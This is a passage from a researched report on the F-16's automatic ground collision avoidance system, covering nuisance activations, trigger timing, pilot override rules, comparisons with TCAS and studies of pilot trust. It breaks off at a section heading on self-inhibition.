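LeClair and colleagues had reported few nuisance activations in 61 hours of flying with NASA's software, including flights around airports. At the Van Nuys rate, they would have seen about 120. The two teams used different versions of the software, and test pilots on planned flights probably fly more predictably than students. Neither report shows how much of the gap these differences explain.

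Needless activations can far outnumber rescues because crashes are rare. LeClair and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents in US private flying at 0.98 per 100,000 flight hours in 2019. Hook and colleagues cite an estimate that ground collision avoidance could prevent up to 26 percent of them, or about one accident every 390,000 hours. At two activations an hour, there would be about 780,000 activations for each fatal accident prevented. The real ratio would be lower, because flights around a training airport are not typical. But even at one needless activation per thousand hours, the goal LeClair and colleagues propose for cruising flight, there would be 390 for every rescue.

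### What a later trigger costs

The simplest cure for nuisance activations is to trigger later, but this leaves less room for error. Over flat ground, a recovery succeeds as long as the combined error in the map, the aircraft's position and the predicted path is smaller than

e = w × T

where w is the rate of descent and T is the available time the software calculates at the moment of takeover. The next table applies this to the fighter in the 30-degree dive and to a light aircraft descending at 2,000 feet per minute, about 10 metres per second.

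| Available time at takeover | Error the fighter can absorb | Error the light aircraft can absorb |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 63 m | 5 m |
| 1.5 seconds | 188 m | 15 m |
| 4 seconds | 500 m | 41 m |
| 8 seconds | 1,000 m | 81 m |

A budget of 1.5 seconds gives the fighter a generous height margin because it descends so fast, but it gives the light aircraft a margin of only about the height of a tree. Map errors are the same for both, so the slower aircraft has to act more seconds ahead to be equally safe from them.

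The Tulsa team simulated 64,493 flights over southern California in random conditions. The software took over in 49,804 of them, and the aircraft hit the ground in 771 of those, a success rate of 98.45 percent. Many of the failures happened in high mountains or close to the speed at which the wings stop producing enough lift. Most recoveries cleared the ground by a comfortable margin, which Hook and colleagues took as a further sign that the software acts too early.

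Several precautions probably contributed to this. The software's predicted paths lay below the paths the simulated aircraft flew. Its terrain map, like the NASA drone's, could only overstate the ground's height, mostly by about 15 feet. The software also added a buffer of 50 feet. In a descent of 2,000 feet per minute, the map error brings the takeover forward by almost half a second and the buffer by 1.5 seconds, which alone uses up all the time that fighter pilots allowed.

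LeClair and colleagues suggest that the system can take over earlier in civil aircraft. From limited flight tests, they judged takeovers with 4 to 10 seconds of available time acceptable for a civilian pilot who is disoriented and unaware of the danger. For comparison, airline pilots are assumed to need about 5 seconds to respond when a traffic collision system tells them to climb or descend. This is compatible with the finding that the timing condition is the same for all aircraft, because Lyons and colleagues describe how late a takeover must be to avoid annoying an alert pilot, while LeClair and colleagues describe when a pilot who has lost track of the ground needs help. The software cannot detect which kind of pilot is flying, so a trigger at 4 seconds would help disoriented pilots but annoy alert ones.

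Suppressing activations in particular places involves the same trade-off. Hook and colleagues propose replacing the rectangles with a set distance from the nearest runway. That would prevent most of the activations they found, but it would also remove protection against hills within that distance. Designers can avoid the trade-off only by reducing the errors or by improving the aircraft's ability to escape. A better map allows a smaller buffer, and a harder pull or an additional escape path lets the system safely wait until the aircraft is closer to the ground.

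### Controllers designed to be nuisance-free

Some recent designs build the nuisance limit into the control software. Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, use a mathematical definition of a "timely and aggressive" recovery. A recovery is timely if the aircraft's minimum distance from the terrain exactly equals the chosen buffer. It is aggressive if at least one control command stays at its permitted maximum until the aircraft is closest to the terrain.

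Their controller doesn't predict a recovery path. It uses a control barrier function, a quantity that stays positive as long as the aircraft is safe. In simplified form, let b be the aircraft's height above the buffer, b′ the rate at which this height changes and b″ its acceleration. The controller enforces

b″ + k₁b′ + k₀b ≥ 0

where k₀ and k₁ are positive numbers that set how early it steps in. When the aircraft is high, k₀b is large and the pilot can dive freely. In a fast descent near the ground, b is small and b′ is strongly negative, so the condition holds only if the aircraft accelerates upwards, and the controller commands a pull-up. With fixed values of k₀ and k₁, it would act too early in some dives and too late in others. Altunkaya and Özkol therefore calculated in advance how its response should vary with pitch, bank and airspeed. A second set of barrier functions keeps the recovery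 from stalling or overstressing the aircraft.

The method needs much less computing than path prediction because it uses only the aircraft's current state. In 850 simulated F-16 dives from random starting conditions, the controller avoided the ground in 849, with no nuisance activations by the mathematical definition. But no pilots rated the recoveries, and the definition doesn't specify how large the buffer should be. A controller with a 500-metre buffer could avoid the ground every time, have no nuisance activations by this definition, and still take control four seconds early in the 30-degree dive. To choose a buffer that pilots will accept, designers still need the comfort thresholds that test pilots measured by flying at the ground.

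## When the pilot may override the system or switch it off

A trigger based on test pilots' comfort thresholds should seldom surprise an alert pilot, but the designers still had to decide whether the pilot or Auto GCAS would have control when the two conflicted. A pilot might want to switch the system off, stop a takeover in progress, start a recovery by hand or take back control afterwards. The F-16's designers treated these as separate powers and restricted mainly the power to interfere with a takeover.

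### Switching the system off

Pilots of operational F-16s can turn the system on or off during a mission, as Lyons and colleagues noted while the Air Force was installing it in the fleet. Switching it off is the pilot's broadest power, because it removes all protection until the pilot turns the system back on. It is also the power a pilot is best placed to use well, because the decision usually comes before any emergency, when the pilot has time to think and is not disoriented.

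According to *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the system on the F-16D that flew the 1998 tests went into standby when the pilot lowered the landing gear, opened the refuelling door or selected the alternate flap setting. Protection returned when the gear came up, so a pilot who broke off a landing did not have to remember to switch the system back on.

The pilot could also make the system less intrusive without switching it off, by choosing the height above the ground that it would protect. For one low-level run, a test pilot named Prosser set this height at 50 feet. He also removed the chevrons, two arrowheads that normally appeared in the head-up display about five seconds before a takeover. He flew over ridges and power lines at about 200 feet and more than 500 knots, and the system never intervened. Such a low setting reduces protection, because a 50-foot error in the terrain map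 would use up the entire margin.

### Why the test team restricted the override

At first, the test team let the pilot override a recovery at any time, and even a slight control input took effect. Pilots insisted on having final authority over their aircraft.

Flight tests convinced the team to take away most of the pilot's ability to steer during a recovery. Skoog, who also directed the 1998 tests, said that the slightest override in the wrong direction would "blast you through" the protected height. In recoveries with a hard pull, overriding for just 0.3 seconds made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet more altitude. The team also discussed the question with F-22 test pilots before making the change.

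A rough calculation for the 30-degree dive in the earlier example shows how much height the aircraft can lose from such a short input. It is descending at 125 metres per second, so it drops about 38 metres in 0.3 seconds without a pull. If the input also lets the pull fall from 5 g to 1 g, the aircraft has to build it up again. The test aircraft added about 4 g per second, so this takes another second, during which the dive flattens only about half as fast as it would at 5 g. The effect is the same as a further half-second delay, which adds about 60 metres to the height lost. The total is close to 100 metres, or 320 feet. The safety buffer in that example was only 60 metres, so the pilot's input would cause the aircraft to hit the ground.

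Under the revised rules, the pilot could not bank the aircraft or swing its nose sideways during a recovery. He could still pull harder than the system did, up to the limit that keeps the wings from stalling. He could also end the recovery by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the control stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force.

These rules separate inputs that may be accidental from a clear command to stop. A pilot might move the stick sideways to oppose the recovery, but might also do so when disoriented or thrown against the side of the cockpit by the manoeuvre. The test aircraft rolled at 180 degrees per second, and Skoog warned that pilots would bang their heads on the canopy. During one recovery on a demonstration flight, a heavy data cartridge broke out of its case and hit the canopy. A pilot could easily knock the stick in such conditions, but one who presses the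 paddle switch almost certainly wants the recovery to stop.

The team probably allowed a harder pull because it nearly always helps. Pulling steepens the dive while the aircraft is still partly upside down, but at 180 degrees per second even a fully inverted aircraft rolls out of that position in half a second.

The 19-pound threshold screens out accidental pushes but not deliberate pushes made in error. In inverted flight, pushing the stick forward raises the nose, so a pilot who wrongly believes the aircraft is upside down may push hard and fly into the ground.

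### What the fielded version allows

The F-16s now in service may not follow the same rules as the 1998 test aircraft. Griffin and colleagues, who worked on the fielded design, wrote in 2012 that the software flying the recovery must be able to "at times cancel out pilot inputs". It can do this because the F-16's stick is connected to the control surfaces only through a computer, which receives electrical signals from the stick and works out how to move the surfaces. On F-16s with digital computers, the recovery software passes commands directly to the part of the program that blends commands from different sources. In the design for older, analogue F-16s, the recovery commands are added to the signals from the stick and pedals, so the software can presumably cancel an input by adding an equal and opposite signal.

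According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system needs no action from the pilot but has a pilot override. It can have an override and still cancel pilot inputs if it works like the test aircraft, which ignored attempts to steer during a recovery but ended the recovery on a deliberate command to stop. The fielded system probably works this way, because its design is an update of the 1998 one. But neither source establishes that the paddle switch and the 19-pound push still have the same effect.

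There is better evidence that the system in service lets the pilot pull harder during a recovery. In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16, and Auto GCAS began a recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. According to an account reposted in *Auto-GCAS at work*, a discussion on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, the student regained consciousness and pulled back on the stick. The load on the aircraft briefly rose from the standard 5 g to 9.1 g. This is a single case reported secondhand, but it matches the rule from the tests.

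### Starting a recovery by hand

A pilot can also request a recovery before the system would start one. In the 1998 test aircraft, either crew member could do this by pulling the gun trigger on the stick. Crews used it to abandon a test run when they became uncomfortable or when engineers on the ground saw that the aircraft had exceeded a limit. In a re-creation of one bombing accident, the dive steepened to 28 degrees instead of the planned 20 or so. The engineers called an abort, and the pilot triggered the recovery about a second early.

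The version in service is called the Pilot Activated Recovery System (PARS). Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, describes it as part of the Auto GCAS software. *Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*, by a flight surgeon named Jedick, describes a demonstration in an F-16. At about 20,000 feet, the pilot rolled upside down and began a 30-degree dive. He then pressed a button, and the computer took control immediately.

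The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) explains that PARS is meant for pilots who recognise that they are disoriented. Fighter Sweep considers disorientation a real threat in the F-16 because the pilot sits high under a canopy with no frame across it. A frame would probably help by giving the pilot a fixed line to compare with the horizon.

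Pilots who press this button give up control voluntarily, so the recovery cannot be a nuisance. It can also start at any height. A pilot who becomes disoriented in cloud at 20,000 feet can press the button at once, whereas Auto GCAS would not act until the aircraft was about to hit the ground.

Dassault designed a similar button for its Falcon 10X business jet. Pressing it returns the aircraft to straight and level flight at a safe speed. Code7700, a website for professional pilots, points out that any one-button recovery requires the pilot to have the presence of mind to press the button. The button therefore cannot replace the automatic takeover for pilots who are unconscious or don't realize they are disoriented.

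### Handing control back

After a recovery, the F-16's system returns control to the pilot automatically. In the test aircraft, a recorded voice then said "You got it!" This announcement is useful because the pilot may not have noticed the takeover. In Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight*, Skoog said that in most saves the pilot did not realise the system had been flying. The system does not move the throttle, so the voice also called "Power! Power!" if the aircraft was too slow to climb properly.

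Returning control to the pilot as soon as the danger ends suits fighter pilots who want to continue a low-level mission, but a civilian pilot who has lost track of the terrain might fly straight back towards it. For light aircraft, LeClair and colleagues therefore recommend that the autopilot by default keep climbing on the heading the aircraft had when the danger ended.

They advise against levelling off at once, because the terrain ahead may still be higher than the aircraft. They also advise against completing a fixed manoeuvre after the danger has passed. If the planned escape is a 180-degree turn and the aircraft is clear after 45 degrees, finishing the turn could take it towards other terrain or into bad weather.

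### What airline pilots do when they may disobey

Airline pilots have much more freedom under the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which is designed to prevent mid-air collisions. When two aircraft are converging, their TCAS units coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. These instructions come 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest to each other. In its basic form, TCAS does not fly the aircraft, so a pilot can override it by doing something else.

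Pilots fairly often don't follow instructions from collision alerting systems. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) cites a 1993 survey in which pilots reported intentionally not following 24.7 percent of TCAS instructions. In the researchers' earlier simulator experiments, pilots did not follow a modified TCAS in 40 percent of approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. Aircraft lost safe separation more often in these cases, so the pilots' judgement was on average worse than the system's.

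Some pilots in the survey had ignored TCAS or turned it off because they could see the other aircraft or had heard its crew's intentions over the radio. TCAS did not have this information, and the pilots may well have been right, so these percentages are not error rates. The 40 percent figure comes from approaches in which aircraft fly unusually close together on purpose, so it does not measure how crews behave in ordinary traffic. Still, designers who assume that every pilot will obey an instruction are likely to overestimate its benefit.

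Pritchett and Hansman give several reasons why pilots second-guess such a system. Pilots may worry that it will miss a danger or recommend too weak a response. They may also have information the system lacks, or trust their own judgement more. Because dangerous encounters are rare, pilots seldom see the system succeed, while each unnecessary alert gives them a reason to doubt the next one. The magazine Flying reported that ACAS X, a newer collision avoidance standard, is intended to reduce false alerts.

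The researchers also tested whether pilots would respond more consistently if they could see the rule behind an alert. Twelve volunteers each completed 36 simulated runs and had to indicate when an aircraft on the parallel approach was veering towards them. None were airline pilots, and three had no flight experience. One alert used a simple rule, that the other aircraft must not enter a zone between the two approaches. When the display showed an alert rule, the volunteers reacted significantly closer to the moment this alert sounded. With a more effective but more complex rule, their reactions varied too much for the researchers to establish an effect of the display.

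The F-16's chevrons use the same idea. They move towards each other as time runs out and touch when the system takes over, so a pilot can see the takeover coming and pull up first. But once the takeover begins, the pilot has no time to examine the reasons for it.

Pritchett and Hansman also considered making instructions mandatory, but objected that this would reduce the pilot to an uninformed and slow-reacting part of the control system. An automatic takeover removes at least the pilot's delay in reacting. Some aircraft designs now use automatic control to avoid other aircraft too. LeClair and colleagues cite European standards for autopilots that fly TCAS manoeuvres, and regard them as a precedent for automatic ground collision avoidance.

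### A civil version with an immediate disconnect

The plan by LeClair and colleagues would give civilian pilots more authority than the 1998 rules gave test pilots. Light aircraft would need a way for the pilot to disconnect the system and immediately regain manual control, most likely the ordinary autopilot disconnect switch. FAA guidance allows pilots to regain control from an autopilot either with such a switch or by physically overpowering the autopilot. The guidance classifies the failure of a disconnect switch as "major", the middle of its severity levels.

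The plan requires distinctive visual and spoken warnings when the system takes control, so that pilots don't disconnect a valid recovery by mistake. The visual warning stays on as long as the terrain is a threat, even if the pilot has disconnected the system. The signal confirming the disconnection may also differ from the normal one, to emphasise that the danger remains.

A pilot who disconnects the takeover by mistake still has a warning, though with all the weaknesses of the older warning systems. The warning also depends on the same terrain map and sensors as the takeover, so if a map error causes a false takeover, a pilot who correctly stops it will probably still see a false warning.

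Airliners are further from having any such system. Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today (2018) that they had no plans for one in the near future. The Dutch aerospace research institute NLR lists the F-16 team's reversal on overrides among the potential hazards of adopting the technology in civil aviation.

### How much authority the pilot should keep

The argument for restricting the override is that the system triggers so late that a pilot who has not pulled up by then is probably distracted, disoriented or unconscious. Any objection from the pilot is therefore least reliable at that moment. Skoog told Plane & Pilot that fighter pilots reached the same conclusion. They told him, "Take me out of the loop," reasoning that a pilot with only a split second left to react obviously does not understand the situation.

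The argument for keeping an override is that the safeguard itself may have failed. Without an override, the pilot could not stop a recovery that was steering the aircraft into danger. The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which faulty automation repeatedly pushed the nose down, showed that such failures can happen.

LeClair and colleagues expect pilots to recognise and stop a false takeover quite reliably in clear daylight, even at fairly low altitude, if the alerts are good. In cloud, the pilot has to compare several instruments before deciding whether the takeover is false, which uses up part of the safety margin. So an override works best when the pilot can see the ground, but pilots are more likely to need the system in cloud, where they are also more likely to misjudge it.

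Whether an override saves more aircraft than it loses depends on how often each kind of mistake occurs. Let V be the number of takeovers that would save an aircraft and m the share of these that pilots would wrongly defeat. Let F be the number of faulty takeovers that would cause a crash and c the share of these that pilots would stop in time. If every defeated rescue ends in a crash, the override helps overall when

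F × c > V × m

Suppose there is one dangerous faulty takeover for every 100 rescues, and pilots stop 90 percent of the faulty ones. The override then does more harm than good if pilots defeat more than 0.9 percent of the rescues. The numbers are hypothetical, but if the system is reliable, even rare mistakes by pilots can outweigh the benefit of the override. The 1998 rules make these mistakes less likely, because a stray movement of the stick no longer defeats a rescue. They reduce pilots' ability to stop faulty takeovers much less, because a pilot who recognises a fault can still press the paddle switch.

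The late trigger also makes conflicts less common, and takeovers are short, which limits what the pilot loses in any remaining conflict. In the 30-degree dive, the roll takes one second and the pull to level flight about 3.3 seconds, so the pilot lacks full control for about 4.3 seconds. Plane & Pilot reports that most takeovers last a second or less, but that can be true only of very slight ones, as when Prosser deliberately skimmed the protected height over a peak.

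A short takeover also leaves little time for an override to be useful. If a pilot needs at least 2 seconds to recognise a fault and respond, as they do with a warning, nearly half of the recovery in this example is over before the override takes effect. At a safe height this delay hardly matters, because even an unnecessary recovery normally ends in a climb.

Slower aircraft have less of both advantages, because their gentler recoveries begin earlier and last longer. Their pilots will more often have good reason to object to a recovery and more time to act, so an immediate disconnect is more valuable in a light aircraft than in a fighter.

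## Why pilots came to trust the system

Auto GCAS only protects pilots who trust it enough to leave it on. At first, it "met fierce resistance" from pilots despite its potential to save lives, according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a slide presentation from the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators.

Researchers define trust in automation as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to what a machine does. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when a pilot turns the system off, and too much leads to misuse, as when a pilot flies lower because he expects the system to save him. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do.

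### Why pilots resisted

Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, studied 15 test pilots before the system entered service in 2014. All had flown it, and they had worked with it for a median of 2.5 years. Each pilot filled in an online questionnaire and then gave an interview. The researchers also watched test missions, attended pilots' conferences and joined the pilots for meals to learn how this small community thought about automation.

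Fighter pilots need great self-confidence to fly in combat. Several of the test pilots said that Auto GCAS would help their colleagues but that they themselves were too competent to need it. The researchers heard a harsher version of this belief from some decision-makers, that "CFIT weeds out the weak". The accident record contradicts it, since Griffin and colleagues found that flying experience had no influence on CFIT rates. But the belief made the system harder to fund, because a device for pilots who make mistakes had to compete with weapons and other combat equipment. Its supporters therefore presented it as a way to improve combat capability as well as safety.

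Koltai and colleagues also heard gossip that Auto GCAS had failed to prevent a crash, when the aircraft did not have it installed. Some pilots believed they had flown with Auto GCAS but had flown with a different system. The researchers attributed the confusion to the military's many acronyms, similar system names, the programme's long history and possibly rumours from its opponents.

### What changed the test pilots' minds

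Lyons and colleagues analysed the test-pilot interviews and found that trust came mainly from the system's ability to avoid false alarms. Pilots did not want an automated system interfering with their missions, and they became much more accepting once they saw that it didn't. In the interviews reported by Koltai and colleagues, pilots said that Auto GCAS never pulled up sooner than they would have. This was a direct result of the nuisance budget, which the engineers had based on test pilots' comfort thresholds.

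The next factor was the system's demonstrated reliability. The test pilots had repeatedly flown at the ground and felt the system recover the aircraft, an experience few pilots in ordinary squadrons would have. They also liked the recovery maneuver, a wings-level 5 g pull-up, because it was what they had been trained to do. The fourth factor was the pair of chevrons in the head-up display, which let them anticipate a takeover.

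Pilots' trust also depended on the people behind the system. Most of the test pilots strongly agreed that they trusted the engineers and managers, and some said their good opinion of the team had made them trust the system before they flew it. They were also more likely to trust a new technology if another pilot presented it, rather than a manager or an engineer. Many thought that younger pilots, whom they called the "Nintendo" generation, would accept the system more easily than older ones. A few expected pilots from more hierarchical cultures to comply more readily, but this was speculation, because the researchers could not recruit any foreign pilots.

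Koltai and colleagues gave the pilots a graph with the system's capability on one axis and their trust in it on the other. A diagonal line showed where trust matched capability. Eleven pilots marked where their trust had started and where it stood at the time. They tended to start well below the line, trusting the system less than its capability warranted, and to end slightly below it. The pilots regarded this remaining caution as healthy scepticism and said it was part of their training.

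In a companion study, Niedober and colleagues gave the same graph to engineers on the programme. Fifteen engineers completed a survey, and 12 of them also gave interviews. The engineers also ended slightly below the line. They said that trusting a system before testing it would be unprofessional, particularly since a mistake could kill the test pilot and not them. One engineer, asked to guess how pilots would mark the graph, drew one point for trust that the system would save the aircraft and another for trust that it would not interfere with the mission. A pilot may be sure that the system would save the aircraft and still turn it off because they don't trust it to stay out of the way of the mission.

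Both groups also rated how much automation they would accept on a ten-level scale. At level 1, the human does the whole job up to handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 10, the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell the human anything. Eighty percent of the engineers and 65 percent of the pilots chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then always informs the human. The pilots' choice is surprising, given their reputation for wanting to be in control.

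Niedober and colleagues took the agreement as a sign that the engineers understood what pilots wanted. The engineers' predictions are weaker evidence for this, because only 46 percent of the engineers guessed that pilots would choose level 7. The programme's history is better evidence, because the 1997 comfort tests let pilots' preferences shape the design from early on.

All of this evidence comes from people who had helped develop or test the system, which Koltai and colleagues acknowledge may have made the answers too positive. The pilots marked their starting point on the graph from memory, after they had come to like the system, so the graph may exaggerate how much their trust grew. The two accounts of the test pilots also come from the same case study, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Interviews can only show what pilots believe convinced them, which is not enough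 to establish, for example, that they would have rejected the system without the chevrons.

### Pilots in ordinary squadrons

Once the Air Force began installing the system in its F-16s, researchers could question pilots who had not helped develop it. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes a four-year field study with planned visits to Air National Guard bases and six other bases, including Aviano in Italy and Osan and Kunsan in South Korea. The Air Force also released a large survey in April 2015.

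For *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016) surveyed 142 operational fighter pilots online to see which factors were associated with trust. These factors fell into three groups: characteristics of the pilot, what the pilot had learned about the system, and the situation. This matches earlier research on automation, much of it from laboratories, and extends the evidence well beyond the few pilots who tested the system.

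Only about 12 percent of the pilots, roughly 17 people, had experienced an activation. The rest had formed their opinion from training, other pilots and flights on which the system did nothing. Firsthand experience of a recovery therefore cannot explain most pilots' trust, although it was important to the test pilots. Each uneventful flight also shows a pilot that the system can stay on without interfering.

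Richardson (2017), in *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*, analysed survey data collected from 142 operational F-16 pilots shortly after the system entered service. According to the model, a standard account of why people adopt new technology, people use a technology if they think it is useful, and they are more likely to think so if it is easy to use. Richardson tested this with structural equation modelling, a statistical method that combines answers to several questions into a measure of each attitude and estimates how strongly the attitudes are related.

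*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019), a journal version of the analysis, reports a strong relationship between perceived usefulness and use of the system. Pilots who found the system easy to use also tended to find it useful, but this link, though statistically significant, was only of medium strength. The weaker link makes sense because Auto GCAS needs no action from the pilot, which leaves little room for pilots to differ much in how easy they find it to use.

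These are associations from a single survey, so they do not show which came first. Pilots may leave the system on because they think it is useful, or they may come to think it is useful after leaving it on without anything bad happening. Pilots who dislike the system may also have been less willing to answer questions about it. Aircraft recordings of how often pilots switch it off would measure acceptance more directly.

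### The first year of the field study

*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reported the field study's first-year results. Researchers interviewed F-16 pilots about how their opinions of the system had formed and changed, how well they understood it, what stories they had heard about it and whether it had affected their flying. The pilots generally received the system well and trusted it to an appropriate degree, while keeping a healthy scepticism, as the test pilots had.

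Saves contributed to this trust. In February 2015 the press reported the first one, which happened over Syria, and by 2017 there were four confirmed saves, according to the slide presentation. The presentation lists visibility among the things that had built trust, along with a transparent design, repeated revision, and extensive interviews and surveys of pilots. Stories of saves can reach every squadron, so they probably influenced many pilots who had never experienced an activation. These stories are selective evidence, however, because a save makes a much better story than a needless pull-up.

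When something went wrong, pilots tended to blame the hardware. This helped preserve trust, since a pilot who thinks a sensor has failed has no reason to doubt the logic that triggers a recovery. Blaming the hardware is right if it did fail. But if the software was at fault, pilots would not criticize it when they should, and engineers might learn of the problem later than they should.

Pilots told Ho and colleagues that activations did not harm a pilot's reputation. This was unexpected, because an activation is evidence that the pilot was about to hit the ground, and some people in the profession believe that good pilots don't crash. Pilots who feared humiliation would have a reason to turn the system off. One possible reason for the finding is that loss of consciousness and disorientation can happen to anyone. Another is that pilots see a colleague who has survived and can talk about it,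 where previously there would have been an accident investigation. However, pilots may be more generous about their colleagues in an interview than among themselves.

The other surprise was that the chevrons might change how pilots flew on operational missions. Test pilots had argued about this before the system entered service.

### The chevrons

The chevrons move together and meet when 1.5 seconds of available time remain. Supporters of the display told Koltai and colleagues that pilots can use it to recover before the system takes over, and that a takeover is less of a shock if it does come. The chevrons also show pilots on ordinary flights that the system is working and that it detects danger in situations similar to those they consider dangerous, which they could otherwise learn only from an activation.

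Opponents worried that pilots would treat the chevrons as a gauge. The display continuously shows how close the aircraft is to a forced recovery, so a pilot who wants to fly as low as possible can descend until the chevrons appear and then hold them just short of meeting. Fighter pilots look for every advantage in combat, and this could become normal practice without anyone intending to be reckless.

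Such a pilot would also lose the important protection of judging height by eye. The chevrons use the same stored terrain map as the recovery, and the 1.5 seconds allow for errors in that map, in the aircraft's position and in the predicted path. If a ridge is higher than the map shows, the chevrons and the recovery will both be late. A pilot judging height by eye will normally notice the error, but one relying on the chevrons may not.

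The test pilots disagreed about whether the chevrons should be on by default. Developmental test pilots, who check that a system works as designed, typically wanted them off, while operational test pilots, who check how it performs in realistic missions, typically wanted them on. Koltai and colleagues suggested that ordinary squadron pilots might not need the chevrons if test pilots had already used them to establish that the system was trustworthy. That would require squadron pilots to take the test pilots' word, which is plausible given how much pilots value their peers' opinions.

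### When pilots trust the system too much

The chevrons are only one possible cause of over-trust. Pilots may also come to believe that Auto GCAS will always save them, and fly more aggressively as a result. Safety researchers call it risk compensation when people respond to a protective device by taking risks they would otherwise avoid. Lyons and colleagues note that the system is designed on the assumption that pilots will fly just as they did before they had it.

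A simple calculation shows how much compensation it would take to cancel the benefit. Let p be the share of would-be crashes that the system prevents, and let k be the factor by which bolder flying multiplies the number of would-be crashes. The risk ratio, which is the collision risk with the system divided by the risk without it, is then

risk ratio = k × (1 − p)

If the system prevents a fraction p of crashes, its benefit disappears when pilots get into k = 1/(1 − p) times as many deadly situations as before. That factor is 50 if the system prevents 98 percent of crashes, 10 if it prevents 90 percent, and 5 if it prevents 80 percent.

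Slightly bolder flying would therefore not undo the gain if the system worked equally well in the new situations, but it might work less well there. The 98 percent figure is a design goal based on past accidents, and the pilots in those accidents were not relying on a system to save them. Pilots who fly lower because of Auto GCAS spend more time near the hazards it handles worst, such as towers missing from the map. They may also keep flying lower when the system is off or has inhibited itself, and p is then zero, so the system offsets none of the added risk.

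There is little evidence that over-trust has made pilots less safe. Three of the 15 test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that having Auto GCAS would change how they flew. One pilot said he flew lower and more comfortably with it. This shows that the effect can occur in an experienced pilot, but the researchers did not measure anyone's altitude, and test pilots often fly low for work. The field study concluded only that the chevrons could change behaviour in service, not that they had.

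Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment to help settle the matter. Some pilots would fly with the chevrons and others without, and the researchers would compare each group's altitude with its altitude on earlier flights. Comparing ordinary flight recordings from before and after the system was introduced would be more realistic, but changes in missions and training could also explain any difference.

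### Pilots who supervise autonomous aircraft

All the studies of Auto GCAS measured acceptance by pilots, the people the system supervises. Their approval was necessary because they could switch the system off, and it was informative because they wanted to survive. An AI agent's acceptance of a safeguard would not be the same kind of evidence. In newer research, pilots supervise machines, which puts them in a position closer to that of an AI agent's operator.

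*The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* draws on interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates. The pilots saw themselves as something like parents to a machine that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its behaviour and might still trust it after an unethical action. Once they considered the machine mature, they would probably lose trust in it after the same action. To trust it again, they would want to understand how it had reached its decision. The teammates were hypothetical, so pilots might be less patient with a real one.

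When someone supervises several machines, one unreliable machine can also lower their trust in the reliable ones. Researchers call this the pull-down effect and had seen it in earlier laboratory studies. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports an experiment that looked for the effect in 13 experienced fighter pilots, some of them retired. In a realistic cockpit simulator, each pilot monitored four drones for errors and chose one to strike a ground target. The pilots flew six scenarios, four of which included an unreliable drone.

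The unreliable drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the others, but monitoring it increased their mental workload. Pilots who trusted a drone more reported less workload. The researchers had given some drones different names and suggested that their capabilities differed, thinking this might help pilots judge them separately, but it had no apparent effect.

The experiment had only 13 pilots, so it could easily have missed a modest pull-down effect. Joseph Lyons, who co-authored both this experiment and the Auto GCAS trust studies, told Dolan that the findings needed to be replicated with other groups and in other fields. Still, the result is consistent with how F-16 pilots blamed particular hardware for faults without giving up on Auto GCAS. Experienced operators may be able to lose confidence in one component while continuing to trust the rest.

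Pilots still have to notice a fault, which is difficult while they are busy with something else. A supervisor who trusts a machine may stop watching it closely, much as the operator of an AI agent may start approving its actions by habit. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) describes a test of a system designed to help pilots divide their attention. Pilots took part in live combat manoeuvres in which an autonomous agent appeared to be flying the aircraft, although its control was simulated. They monitored the agent while carrying out other combat tasks, with and without the attention system. The researchers tracked where the pilots looked and measured their workload, performance and trust.

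With the attention system, the pilots performed their tasks better, reported more trust and had a lower workload. The improvement in performance is more reassuring than the increase in trust, because greater trust in an autonomous aircraft is desirable only if it is warranted.

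## How the safeguard's own failures are limited and certified

A pilot who trusts Auto GCAS will seldom question a takeover, and a fighter pilot has only a few seconds to do so. The designers therefore could not rely on pilots to catch the system's faults. They had to make dangerous faults rare and design the system to do nothing when it detected a fault.

### Redundant hardware and integrity monitors

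Because building every component to the highest standard would have been expensive, Griffin and colleagues reserved that standard for the flight control coupler, the software that commands the recovery manoeuvre on request. A fault in the coupler could move the controls when nothing is wrong. It therefore runs on redundant computers, in which several channels do the same job, and engineers must test it as strictly as any other part that safe flight depends on. The software that scans the terrain and predicts the aircraft's path can run on ordinary computers without a backup.

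Because those computers can fail, the coupler must not act on every request they send. The team added integrity monitors, programs inside the flight control system that check the health of the other components and determine whether a recovery would be safe. Only the redundant part of the system can start a recovery, even though an unreliable component can request one.

The engineers were equally cautious with the older F-16s. Their analogue flight computer has four redundant branches, each with five circuit cards and a spare slot. Changing the existing circuits would have meant repeating many safety tests, both simulated and in flight, and a new digital computer would have cost too much. So the engineers put one digital card in each spare slot, linked the four cards so that they could manage failures together, and left the circuits that keep the aircraft stable unchanged. By 2012 one modified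 computer had passed its first tests for electromagnetic interference, vibration, temperature and altitude.

### When the system inhibits itself

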